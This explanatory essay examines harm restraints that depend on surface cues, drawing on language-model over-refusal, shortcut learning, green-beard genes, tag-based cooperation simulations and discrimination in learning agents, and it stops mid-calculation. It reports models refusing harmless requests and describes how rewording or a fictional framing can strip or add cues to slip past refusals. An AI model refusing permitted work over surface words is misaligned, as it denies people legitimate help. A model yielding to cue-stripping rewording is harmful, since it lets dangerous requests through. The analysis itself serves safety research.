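# Harm restraints that depend on surface cues, and how they fail when the cues change

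## What it means for a restraint to depend on a cue

Some systems hold back from harm only when they detect a sign that usually goes with it. For example, a chatbot that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program and is something programmers do every day. It reacts to the word because the word also appears in requests that it should refuse.

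*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs harmless questions with harmful near-twins, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". Llama 2, which Meta released that year, fully refused 7 of the 25 harmless questions in which an alarming word had an innocent second meaning, and partly refused 6 more. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal drugs. Some newer models do much better. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused none of 25 questions of this sort, and *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) prints a correct answer to the Python question from a model trained to sketch a reply and check it for safety before answering. The example is a little dated as a complaint about chatbots, but it is still the easiest introduction to the problem of restraints that depend on surface cues, which also affects organisms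 that help only those with a certain marking and simulated agents that spare only those of a certain colour.

A restraint is a learned or evolved disposition to avoid doing harm, for example by refusing a request or not attacking another agent. Its target class is the set of cases where it should apply, such as protected beings or requests that would harm someone. A cue is an easily detected feature that accompanied the target class during training or evolution but does not define it. In the Python case, the restraint is refusal, the target class is harmful requests, and the cue is the word "kill".

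A restraint that depends on a cue can fail in two ways. A missed harm occurs when a harmful case lacks the cue and the restraint stays off, as when someone uses bland, technical words to ask for help hurting a person. A false restraint occurs when a harmless case has the cue and the restraint switches on. In language models, false restraint is called over-refusal.

### Where the restraint comes from

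A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that writes its answers one piece of text at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a lot of text, then on examples of instructions paired with good responses. A model with only that training will often follow harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones. Safety training is a further step that teaches it to refuse certain requests.

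The amount of safety training needed can be quite small. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to a training set of 20,000 general ones, pairing most of the harmful instructions with a refusal. Adding 100 made the models' responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes the rewarded kind of action more often. The agent may be a language model rewarded for refusing, or a video game character rewarded for reaching a coin. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, draws on an article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel to explain that a chatbot trained this way will probably refuse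 a question that is statistically close to a forbidden one, whether it concerns poisoning a colleague or tying a noose. Statistical closeness to a forbidden request differs from harm, though the two nearly always coincide in the training examples.

### Two rules that earn the same marks

Suppose a network could learn either the rule "hold back when the cue is present" or the rule "hold back when someone would be harmed". Training penalises differences between the network's output and the desired output, regardless of the reason for the output. Both rules lead the network to refuse a request to kill a neighbour and to answer a request for a bread recipe, so neither rule incurs a penalty on these requests. The penalties differ only on cases where the two rules produce different outputs.

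A line of algebra makes this exact. Let *m* be the penalty for a missed harm and *f* the penalty for a false restraint, and assume that the harm rule is always right. Then, averaged over the training data,

extra penalty of the cue rule = *m* × P(harm without cue) + *f* × P(cue without harm),

where P is the share of training cases of that kind. If the data contain no such cases, the extra penalty is exactly zero, and collecting more data of the same sort leaves it at zero. If they contain a few, the penalty is small, and a large network may simply absorb them as exceptions. It could learn that Python processes are fine to kill and still refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon.

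In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) contrast blowing up a balloon with blowing up a house. They write the signal in a prompt *x* as a sum, φ(*x*) = φ_sem(*x*) + φ_surf(*x*), where φ_sem represents what the person wants and φ_surf represents the surface pattern of the words. They offer the sum as an aid to reasoning, not as a description of separate parts inside a network. In ordinary safety data the two terms rise and fall together, so a model can learn to refuse based on φ_surf when it should refuse based on φ_sem. Pairs such as the house and the balloon separate the terms because the wording is similar but the person wants something different.

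Such pairs seem to be scarce in training data. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model that Bianchi and colleagues tested was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless lookalike questions, and they suspected that the training set contained too few lookalikes. Röttger and colleagues supposed that words like "killing" had occurred mostly in unsafe contexts when Meta trained Llama 2, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. They also noticed that on questions about violence in video games and other safe settings, Llama 2 mostly recognised that the setting was safe but refused anyway. This fits their explanation less well, because it means a model can react to a word without having missed the context.

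A video game gives cleaner evidence because the experimenter controls how often the rules disagree. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards in training, and the agent had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. CoinRun concerns a goal rather than a restraint, but the same logic applies. A few training cases in which two rules disagree can teach an agent which one to follow, which even a large number of agreeing cases cannot do.

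The number of training examples needed to separate the cue from the goal varies. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only within the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues spread the target over a growing region around one corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. The size of a dataset therefore doesn't show whether it contains enough examples in which the cue and the goal disagree.

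### Shortcut learning

Research on image recognition provides the general account of why a network would prefer the cue rule when the two rules perform equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard statement of that account. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Shortcut learning is the tendency to acquire such rules instead of the intended ones.

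In their toy example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to sort these images almost perfectly, and did just as well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because the network had sorted by location. At least three rules fitted the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those images showed that the researchers meant shape.

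When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning everything about the network and its training that makes some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics. The most common training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. A single word is simpler to detect than the consequences of answering a question. But inductive bias can also rule out a shortcut. In the toy example, a convolutional network could not have used location, because it processes every part of an image in the same way.

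Larger cases follow the same pattern. Networks that recognised cows well on grass failed on cows at the beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays performed poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and to factor in how common pneumonia was there. Animals also rely on such cues, as when rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour were smelling the paint.

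Evolution also selects for results, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. Langosco and colleagues point out that humans care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants, although selection favoured those concerns because they aided reproduction. An evolved restraint can depend on a cue for the same reason a learned one can, which is that responding to the cue worked as long as it coincided with the cases that called for restraint.

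Shortcuts are also hard to notice. Developers usually test a network on examples held back from the same collection as the training data, where the cue still accompanies the target class. A network can therefore score well whether it learned the shortcut or the intended rule. To tell which it learned, developers need a test where the cue appears without the target class, or the class without the cue.

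### Counting the errors

As an invented illustration, suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests and refuses exactly those that contain an alarming word. The word appears in 96% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Then there is a shift, meaning a change in how often the cue accompanies the target class. The word now appears in 20% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, but the model stays the same.

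| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 960 | 200 |
| Missed harms | 40 | 800 |
| Harmless requests answered | 950 | 700 |
| False restraints | 50 | 300 |
| Correct decisions out of 2,000 | 1,910 | 900 |

Before the shift, the rule is right 95.5% of the time, and a developer could easily mistake it for an understanding of harm. Afterwards it does worse than a coin toss, which would get about 1,000 right. The share of refusals that fall on harmful requests also drops from 95% to 40%.

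Even before any shift, testing on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests makes the rule's refusals look more accurate than they would be if harmful requests were rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the rule refuses 96% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, as it did originally, it stops 96 harmful requests, misses 4 and refuses 495 harmless ones. About five in six of its refusals are then mistakes.

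Missing a harmful request and flagging a harmless one are not equally bad, so developers sometimes choose to make more of one error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, that detects dangerous biology requests and passes them to a less capable model. At launch it diverted almost all biology questions. Anthropic accepted the many false positives because a single miss could be catastrophic. In August 2026 an update reduced these diversions by about 85%, and in the company's checks the classifier still generally triggered on harmful material. The improvement came from retraining the classifier on finer distinctions. Changing only how cautious it was would have traded one error for the other. Anthropic's results for its Sonnet 5 model on coding tasks related to cybersecurity show something like that trade. The model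 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused harmless ones more often.

Biology also shows a limit of the harm rule itself. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same instructions. When the text of a request does not settle whether harm will follow, even a careful reading cannot ensure that the researcher gets help and the attacker does not.

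### What makes a cue come loose

A cue can also become rarer or more common because the setting changes, without anyone trying to fool the system. For example, a company might take a chatbot whose safety training drew on general conversation and offer it to programmers, who routinely write about killing processes and executing commands. A shift of this kind occurred when the X-ray system was used in new hospitals.

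Sometimes a person with a harmful aim removes the cue by rewording the request, and the restraint then misses more harms. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors with harmful aims know how to do this in biology, by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. When the cue marks a being as protected, removing it takes away the victim's protection.

Sometimes a person or another organism adds the cue. Planting alarming words in harmless text can make a model refuse to work on it, which is a nuisance but gains the person little. Adding a cue is much more useful when it brings protection or help, and mimics in nature depend on this benefit.

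A cue is easier to exploit when it takes less effort to change. If success is worth *g*, an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and changing the cue takes effort *c*, then trying is worthwhile when *p* × *g* exceeds *c*. Changing a word takes almost no effort, so even a small gain justifies it, and someone who fails can try again. The same applies to cues that suggest a request is harmless. Most people use a phrase such as "in a video game" honestly, but anyone else can add it just as easily. Röttger and colleagues suggest that refusing some innocent requests about fiction may be worthwhile, since such a phrase could otherwise get a model to comply with the most malicious ones.

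Some changes to a request defeat the attacker's purpose. A person who wants instructions for a particular harmful act has to convey which act it is. If the restraint responds to that content, disguising the request well enough to escape it also tends to spoil the answer. This gives no protection when the setting changes by itself, because no attacker has to give anything up. But how much an attacker loses by hiding a cue matters a great deal in tests of deliberate misuse, because a cue that accompanies 96% of harmful requests from people with no reason to hide it may accompany very few from people who know what the system reacts to.

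## Evolved tags that decide who is helped or spared

Red fire ant workers that carry one version of a gene called Gp-9 can smell whether a prospective queen carries it too, and they behead her if she doesn't. Natural selection has tied their restraint to an odour, which serves as a tag, meaning an observable marker that others use to decide whether to help or spare its bearer.

### Green beards

In a 1964 thought experiment, the biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene, or a tight cluster of genes, that gives its bearer a visible marker, lets the bearer recognise that marker in others, and causes it to help them to its own disadvantage. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of such a marker, and these genes are now called green-beard genes. Such a gene can spread because the help goes to others that carry copies of it, even if they are not relatives.

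In *Greenbeards*, Gardner and West (2010) use Hamilton's rule to work out when this happens. Selection favours a trait if *rB* − *C* > 0, where *C* is the fitness the actor loses, *B* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness at the gene in question. Relatedness measures how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the gene, on a scale where 0 means no likelier than average and 1 means certain. A green-beard helper gives only to carriers, so *r* = 1, and the gene spreads whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, however rare the gene is.

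The fire ants' gene works by harming non-carriers, and such a gene is harder to establish. If a share *p* of the population carries the gene, relatedness averages zero only if *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *r* = 0, so a non-carrier's relatedness to a carrier is *r* = −*p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.1 that is −1/9, and an attack helps the gene only if the victim loses more than nine times as much fitness as the attacker. At *p* = 0.5 the victim only has to lose more than the attacker. A gene for killing non-carriers therefore does badly while it is rare, unless its carriers live close together, and does better as it spreads.

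Once every individual carries the tag, no attacks occur, so an observer cannot tell whether the animals would spare any individual or only those with the tag. Developers likewise cannot tell two rules apart using test cases where the rules agree. Biologists could observe fire ants killing non-carriers because two copies of the gene version are lethal, which keeps non-carriers in the population.

Hamilton imagined a single gene that gives its bearers a marker and makes them help others who have it. A mutation that removed the helping but left the marker would produce what Gardner and West call a falsebeard, which receives help and gives none. More generally, a mimic is an agent that displays the protected tag without showing the help or restraint of the tag's other bearers. For example, some parasites can live in ants' nests and eat the brood because the ants mistake them for members of the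 colony.

### A model with tags and tolerance

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, used computer simulations to test whether arbitrary tags could sustain help among agents that remember nothing and rarely meet twice. Each of 100 agents had a tag *t*, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance *T* of zero or more. Agent A donated to agent B when

|*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>| ≤ *T*<sub>A</sub>.

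Each donation lowered the donor's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. In each generation, every agent had three chances to donate to partners drawn at random. The program then compared each agent with another chosen at random, and the higher scorer left an offspring with the same tag and tolerance. The offspring had a 0.1 probability of getting a new random tag and a 0.1 probability of getting a slightly different tolerance. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents took 73.6% of their chances to donate.

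The donation rate fluctuated widely. In a typical run, agents began with an average tolerance of about 0.5 and donated about 67% of the time. Less tolerant agents did better because they received help from tolerant ones and gave less. By generation 70, the average tolerance had fallen to 0.020 and the donation rate to 43%. Then a group with nearly identical tags happened to prosper, and soon 75–80% of the population had tags within one another's tolerance. Occasionally a mutant appeared whose tag was close enough for this cluster to help it, but whose own tolerance was too narrow to help the cluster in return. Its descendants multiplied and donations dropped. Donations recovered once these descendants, who shared its tag and so helped one another, made up most of the population.

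The donation rate also depended on the settings. It stayed below 5% with one or two chances to donate per generation, but rose to 79.2% with ten. It held at 73.5% when the cost of donating was 0.3, but fell to 2.2% when the cost was 0.6.

Traulsen and Schuster's *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation* explains the cycles using a simpler model with two tags, red and blue, and two tolerances, so that an agent helps either everyone or only its own colour. Each donation has a benefit *b* and a cost *c*. When a red agent meets a tolerant blue one, it earns *b* − *c* if it helps everyone and *b* if it helps only reds. If the blue agent is intolerant, the red agent earns −*c* if it helps everyone and 0 if it helps only reds. The intolerant agent never does worse, so something other than payoff has to push tolerance back up. In the original model, tolerance drifted upward because the program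 set it to zero whenever a mutation would have made it negative. When Traulsen and Schuster repeated the simulations, 50.0% of tolerance mutations raised it and only 39.8% lowered it. Without an upward drift, their simplified model settled on a single tag and the cycles stopped.

A more serious consequence of the floor at zero was that no agent could refuse to help another with exactly its own tag, because identical tags differ by 0, which is within every tolerance the program allowed. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) recounts Roberts and Sherratt's objection that this made the evolution of cooperation unsurprising. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall a millionth below zero, so that an agent could refuse even its exact match, the donation rate dropped to about 1.5%. The model's creators replied in 2002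 that cooperation could still emerge if agents had an inherited switch for never donating, but conceded that it did so only under some conditions.

### Why mimics win in a mixed population

A short calculation shows why the objection matters. Suppose a share *d* of the population are donors, which have the tag and help anyone else who has it. A share *m* are mimics, which have the tag but never help. The rest have no tag and neither give nor receive help. Each agent meets one random partner it might help and one that might help it.

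Any tagged agent receives *b* when its partner is a donor, which has probability *d*. A donor also pays *c* whenever its partner has the tag, which has probability *d* + *m*. The average payoffs are therefore

donors: *bd* − *c*(*d* + *m*)

mimics: *bd*

and mimics lead by *c*(*d* + *m*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.1, donors earn 0.6 − 0.07 = 0.53 and mimics earn 0.60.

The mimics' lead over donors does not depend on the benefit *b*, because a mimic is as likely as a donor to receive help, so making help more valuable raises both payoffs equally. With these parameter values, donors also do better than untagged agents, whose payoff is zero, until mimics outnumber donors by nine to one. The tag can therefore continue to benefit all its bearers while mimics replace the donors.

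Mimics have the same lead if agents spare one another instead of helping. Suppose an attack gains the attacker *c* and takes *b* from the victim. Restrained agents attack only the untagged, while mimics and untagged agents attack everyone. Restrained agents and mimics are attacked equally often because nobody can tell them apart, but a restrained agent gives up *c* whenever it meets a tagged partner. The mimic therefore leads by *c*(*d* + *m*) again.

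Leaving mimics out of a model can hide the threat they pose to cooperation. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, points out that the economist Robert Frank's model of honesty contains honest agents with one signal and dishonest agents with another. If a dishonest agent can carry the honest signal, it invades and cooperation dies out. Koliofotis argues that real emotions may avoid this problem because a single emotion produces both the behaviour and its outward sign, such as a blush, so a person can't easily have one without the other.

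Later researchers re-implemented the tolerance model and varied how thoroughly an agent could cheat. The table shows the donation rate at the end of the runs. The last two columns use a mutation rate of 0.01 instead of the original 0.1. They differ only in whether agents meet and compete with the whole population or just their two nearest neighbours.

| How far an agent can cheat | Original settings | Whole population | Two neighbours |
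|---|---|---|---|
| It must help an identical tag | 73.8% | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| Its tolerance can fall below zero | 3.8% | 8.4% | 86.6% |
| It can switch helping off, and mutation can restore it | 1.6% | 1.5% | 15.7% |
| It can switch helping off for good | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Permanent mimics took over under every combination of settings the researchers tried, usually within 10 to 20 generations. They are also the most realistic kind of mimic for many purposes, since a parasite in an ants' nest will not mutate into a helpful ant. The original 73.6% is best read as a result about populations where complete mimicry is impossible.

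### Neighbours and new tags

Local interaction raised donations so much in the table's second row because offspring stayed near their parents, and donors therefore met other donors more often than chance would predict. To add this to the calculation, let everyone bear the tag, and let each agent meet its own type with probability *r* and a random agent otherwise. A donor now meets a donor with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*, a mimic does so with probability (1 − *r*)*d*, and a donor always pays *c*. The donor's payoff minus the mimic's is

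*b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*] − *c* − *b*(1 − *r*)*d* = *rb* − *c*.

This is Hamilton's rule again. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, donors win once *r* exceeds 0.1. Everyone has the tag, so it contributes nothing here, and donors win because they live near other donors.

In Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model of ethnocentrism, which means helping the in-group and refusing the out-group, agents live on a grid and interact with up to four neighbours. Each agent inherits a tag and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours with the same tag and one for whether to help neighbours with a different tag. Humanitarian agents help both groups, ethnocentric agents help only neighbours with the same tag, traitors help only those with a different tag, and selfish agents help neither. Receiving help raises an agent's chance of placing a copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell, and giving help lowers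 it. After an early period of competition, ethnocentric agents dominated the population.

In *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One’s Children Close Fuels It*, Kaznatcheev and Shultz removed parts of this model to see which were necessary. They used a 50-by-50 grid and four tags, and ran each version 30 times for 1,000 cycles at each setting. When offspring landed in random cells, cooperation never took hold, with or without tags. When offspring stayed beside their parents, cooperation rose to about the same peak with tags as without them. Tags began to matter at around 300 cycles, when the grid had filled up and clusters of helpers collided with clusters of selfish agents. The proportion of cooperation with tags and without them came to differ by over 40% when recipients gained only twice what helpers lost, but by under 10% when recipients gained four times what helpers lost.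 In this model, then, tags preserve cooperation that local reproduction has created.

Help can also persist if new tags keep appearing. When a population shares one tag, a single mimic with that tag can exploit everyone. But if a donor's offspring mutates to a new tag, it can start a group whose help existing mimics cannot get, and the group prospers until a mimic arises inside it. McAvity and colleagues cite work in which cooperation prevails this way, even when agents can refuse to help those with exactly their own tag, as long as tags mutate faster than strategies. Help then persists in the population as a whole, although no tag stays reliable for long.

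Most of these simulated worlds offer agents no way to get ahead except through donations. Spector, Klein and Perry tried a richer one in *Tags and the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Environments*. Evolving programs steered flying agents between moving food sources, and a donor lost as much food as the recipient gained. On average, 21.0% of agents shared food when they could recognise others by a tag, compared with 12.1% when they could not recognise others at all and 27.3% when they could compare whole programs. An agent counted as sharing if it gave food even once in its life, so these figures don't measure how much food changed hands.

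### From whom to help to whom to exploit

An ethnocentric agent uses tags to pick out relatives to help, so it refuses strangers with other tags. With four tags and four strategies, there are 16 kinds of agent, and 12 of them have a different tag from any given agent. An ethnocentric agent helps none of those 12, although six of them, the humanitarians and traitors with the other three tags, would help it. Kaznatcheev and Shultz argue that ethnocentric agents keep up their numbers once the grid is full by taking help from humanitarians with other tags and giving nothing back. A humanitarian's generosity doesn't change how it is treated, because the ethnocentric agent responds only to the tag.

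Agents can evolve to help only those who share their tag without comparing others with themselves. In McAvity and colleagues' model, each of 40,000 agents inherited a list of which tags to help and which to refuse, but had no information about its own tag. The survivors still helped only agents with their own tag, and refused others along the borders between clusters. When the cost of helping was below a quarter of the benefit, agents cooperated about 90% of the time however many tags existed. When it was between a quarter and a half, cooperation rose with the number of tags. But such an average can be high even when agents refuse nearly everyone with a different tag, because most of their neighbours share their own.

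Other conditions favour helping everyone. Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, simulated agents on a landscape where some sites were permanently uninhabitable. When there were many tags, helpers gave up little and these sites were not too tightly clustered, unconditional helpers flourished and ethnocentric ones declined sharply. The agents played the Snowdrift game, in which a helper still gains overall when its partner does nothing, as when one of two stranded drivers clears the road alone. A helper therefore loses much less by meeting a mimic than in the calculation above, so the result doesn't transfer directly to help that benefits only the recipient.

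### What evolved in digital organisms

If several cues are available, selection may replace a poor one with a better one. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, using Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for space. Each donation used 5 units of the donor's energy and gave a neighbour 50, and an organism could donate at most 100 times. They added instructions for donating under different targeting rules, let the organisms evolve in 50 runs per experiment, and counted how often the final populations used each rule.

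Under kin targeting, organisms donated to their parents and offspring. They evolved to use this rule nearly the maximum number of times when the only alternative was to donate at random. Under similarity targeting, they donated to neighbours whose 100-instruction genomes differed from their own by fewer than 15 changes. Similarity was a better guide than kinship to whether the recipient carried the same genes for helping, since about 35% of donations to kin had gone to relatives that differed by more than 15 changes. When both rules were available, each organism used similarity targeting about 90 times and kin targeting fewer than 10 times.

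Under green-beard targeting, organisms donated only to neighbours that made green-beard donations themselves. The researchers expected this rule to win because it excluded organisms that gave nothing, but it lost to similarity targeting. A single donation was enough to qualify, so an organism that gave once and collected from everyone did better than one that gave twice. The researchers then raised the number of donations needed to qualify to 25, 50 and 100, and each time organisms evolved to give roughly that number and hardly any more. With the requirement at 100, green-beard targeting beat its rivals, as did a rule under which organisms donated only to those that gave exactly as often as they did.

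A restraint can fail in this way when it comes in degrees, because individuals gain by doing the least that still earns protection. Clune and colleagues note that the known green beards in nature involve yes-or-no acts, such as killing or not killing, which can't be done in smaller amounts. Their experiment also excluded complete mimics by running each new organism in a separate test environment to check that it really made green-beard donations, which no ant or amoeba can do. The result supports the claim that selection favours accurate cues when they exist, but it doesn't show that a cue that can be faked would survive.

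### A green beard in social amoebae

The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells when food is available. When the cells starve, they gather into a multicellular body in which about 80% become spores and about 20% die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. A strain that contributes to the spores but not the stalk benefits from the deaths of other strains' cells.

Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, studied two linked genes that vary greatly between strains. The gene tgrC1 produces a signal on the cell surface, and tgrB1 produces the receptor that binds a matching signal. They mixed equal numbers of ordinary cells and mutants whose receptor was always active. The mutants gathered where the stalk forms, and the ordinary cells made about 24% more spores than the same number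 did in a pure population.

The researchers also made a mimic by disabling tgrB1 and leaving the signal intact. In a pure population, the mimics made fewer than 200,000 spores. When mixed with ordinary cells, they made 1.4 million and largely stayed out of the stalk, while their partners' output fell by 24%. They could exploit only partners with the matching version of the signal, and cells lacking both genes could not cheat.

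These experiments are strong evidence that the tag controls whom a cell can exploit. The evidence that altruism reduces a cell's own spore production is weaker, because the mutants with the always-active receptor did not make significantly fewer spores in the mixture. The results also suggest that such mimics have not taken over in the wild because cells need tgrB1 for normal development, so a strain without it does very badly when it has no victims nearby. Gardner and West similarly suggest that green beards turn up mostly in microbes because microbes' genes and traits are more simply connected, which makes it harder for a mutation to remove the behaviour and keep the marker.

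### What carries over to trained systems

Most of this work concerns help that lowers the helper's own fitness. The calculation for attacks extends it to restraint, but only where the attacker would benefit. A chatbot gains nothing by answering a harmful request unless its training rewards the answer, so dropping its restraint saves it no *c*. The user who wants the answer does gain, so the pressure to exploit a chatbot's cues comes mainly from users.

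Selection also differs from gradient training, the usual method of reducing a neural network's penalty by repeated small changes to its values. In a tag model, mimics leave more offspring than donors, and the donors' rule dies out. A language model in use doesn't undergo this selection, so if people learn to forge a cue, the model will keep making the same mistake until its developers retrain it. They can add training examples in which the cue appears without the target class, or the class without the cue. No one adds such examples in evolution, although the presence of mimics can make a more discriminating rule advantageous.

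The calculation's main lesson does carry over: a tag comes to protect its bearers because of how its usual bearers behave, and it then gives the same protection to anyone else who displays it. One way to avoid this is to let agents observe something that changes when their behaviour changes. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies this in pairs of learning agents. Unlike agents that choose partners by colour, these agents see a number measuring how differently the two of them make decisions.

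In one example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each agent has a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes between itself and the other agent, which includes a random error between 0 and 1, is no greater than that threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 3. If one agent then lowers its threshold by a small amount *x*, it cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*, because its threshold has fallen and the observed difference has grown. The other agent also observes the larger difference, but its threshold hasn't changed, so it cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. The first agent gains 2*x* by defecting more often but loses 3*x* in help, leaving it with 3 − *x*. A mimic in the tag models doesn't lose help this way, because its tag stays the same when it stops helping.

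Even with this better signal, training did not reliably lead to cooperation. When two neural networks started from random values and each was trained in turn to do as well as possible against the other, they generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first been trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

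## Reinforcement learning agents that rely on a visible marker

An agent can learn from experience to treat others according to their colour, without inheriting a rule about tags, if colour has been a good guide to how others behave. Economists call this statistical discrimination, or judging individuals by a visible trait because it has tended to accompany a quality that is harder to observe. An employer who discriminates this way may have nothing against a group and only want good workers, but still turns down good workers from that group.

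*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reinforcement learning produces this behaviour. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, built a video game in which agents choose partners, and varied how well a partner's colour predicted its conduct.

### The boat race

In the game, six players stand on a river bank and earn rewards by crossing to eat apples on the other side. A boat needs two rowers. If both paddle, it moves one cell every three time steps. If either flails instead, the boat has only a 10% chance of moving, and a partner who is paddling loses 0.5 points. Paddling earns more than flailing when enough other players paddle too. In a group with three paddlers and two flailers, a sixth player earned about 800 points by paddling and about 490 by flailing.

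An episode consists of two or eight races, and players have time to pick a partner before each one. Every player has a visible colour and badge. The colour, purple or teal, stays the same across episodes. The badge, a block of four dark or white pixels, identifies the player within a single episode and then changes. It doesn't help an agent judge a stranger, but an agent that remembers badges can return to a good partner and avoid a bad one.

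The learning agents trained among bots that always paddled (cooperators) or always flailed (defectors). Each community had 20 bots, ten of each colour and ten of each rowing style. The researchers varied only the match between colour and rowing style, in 11 steps from every purple bot cooperating to every purple bot defecting. They then tested each learner for 50 episodes among unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to their rowing style.

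To measure discrimination, they counted how often a learner shared a boat with each kind of bot and calculated

*D* = |*P*<sub>pc</sub> − *P*<sub>tc</sub>| + |*P*<sub>pd</sub> − *P*<sub>td</sub>| − |*P*<sub>pc</sub> − *P*<sub>pd</sub>| − |*P*<sub>tc</sub> − *P*<sub>td</sub>|,

where p and t stand for purple and teal, and c and d for cooperator and defector. Suppose a learner rows with 20 purple cooperators, 20 purple defectors and 5 of each kind of teal bot. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30, because it chooses by colour. If it rows with 20 cooperators and 5 defectors of each colour, the index is −30, because it chooses by behaviour. An agent that picks at random will usually score between −10 and 10.

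Learners from unbiased communities scored slightly below zero in their last race. Learners from highly biased communities always scored above zero, and some came close to the maximum, even though colour no longer predicted anything. The table gives the average index. Agents with memory had a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, while the others responded only to the current image.

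| Races per episode | Memory | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 | No | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 | Yes | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only the agents with memory discriminated less by the end of an episode than at the start. But random choice might produce an average of 4.6, and no agent chose by behaviour as strongly as others chose by colour. Eight races are enough for an agent to row with all five other players and finish with one it knows to be a cooperator. The badges made this possible, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concluded that all their agents acted most like one that picks a colour and learns nothing from the result.

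Discrimination rose roughly in proportion to the bias in the training community. The researchers had expected a more abrupt rise, since an agent that maximises reward should exploit even a weak correlation fully. They suggest that agents relied on colour only partly because each episode included just five bots, whose colours and habits might not match those of the whole community. If so, even a slight drop in a cue's reliability during training should weaken an agent's dependence on it. The study trained only one learner of each colour for each combination of settings, so individual results are noisy, but the pattern appeared with two learning algorithms, with and without memory.

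Partner choice is indirect evidence about restraint from harm. A teal cooperator that no one picks misses a race, but no one attacks it, and sparing it did not require the learners to give up anything they wanted. The experiment does show that an agent can have evidence of others' behaviour and still rely on colour, if colour worked well enough in training.

### When the favoured colour stops marking cooperators

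The same researchers worked out what different policies should earn in theory. Let *R* be the payoff from cooperating with a cooperator, *S* the payoff from cooperating with a defector, *k* the number of rounds, and ρ the chance that a partner of the favoured colour cooperates. An agent that goes only by colour earns

*k*[ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S*].

An agent that starts with the favoured colour but leaves any partner that defects, and then tries another of the same colour, earns

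*kR* − [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × [1 − (1 − ρ)<sup>*k*</sup>] × (*R* − *S*).

An agent that uses colour only to pick its first partner, watches how everyone behaves in that round, and afterwards picks only cooperators earns

(*k* − 1)*R* + ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S*.

The paper doesn't apply these formulas to a shift, so the table below adds that calculation for a fall in ρ from 0.9 to 0.1, with *k* = 8, *R* = 3 and *S* = 0. The calculation assumes that training has ended, so each agent keeps favouring the same colour.

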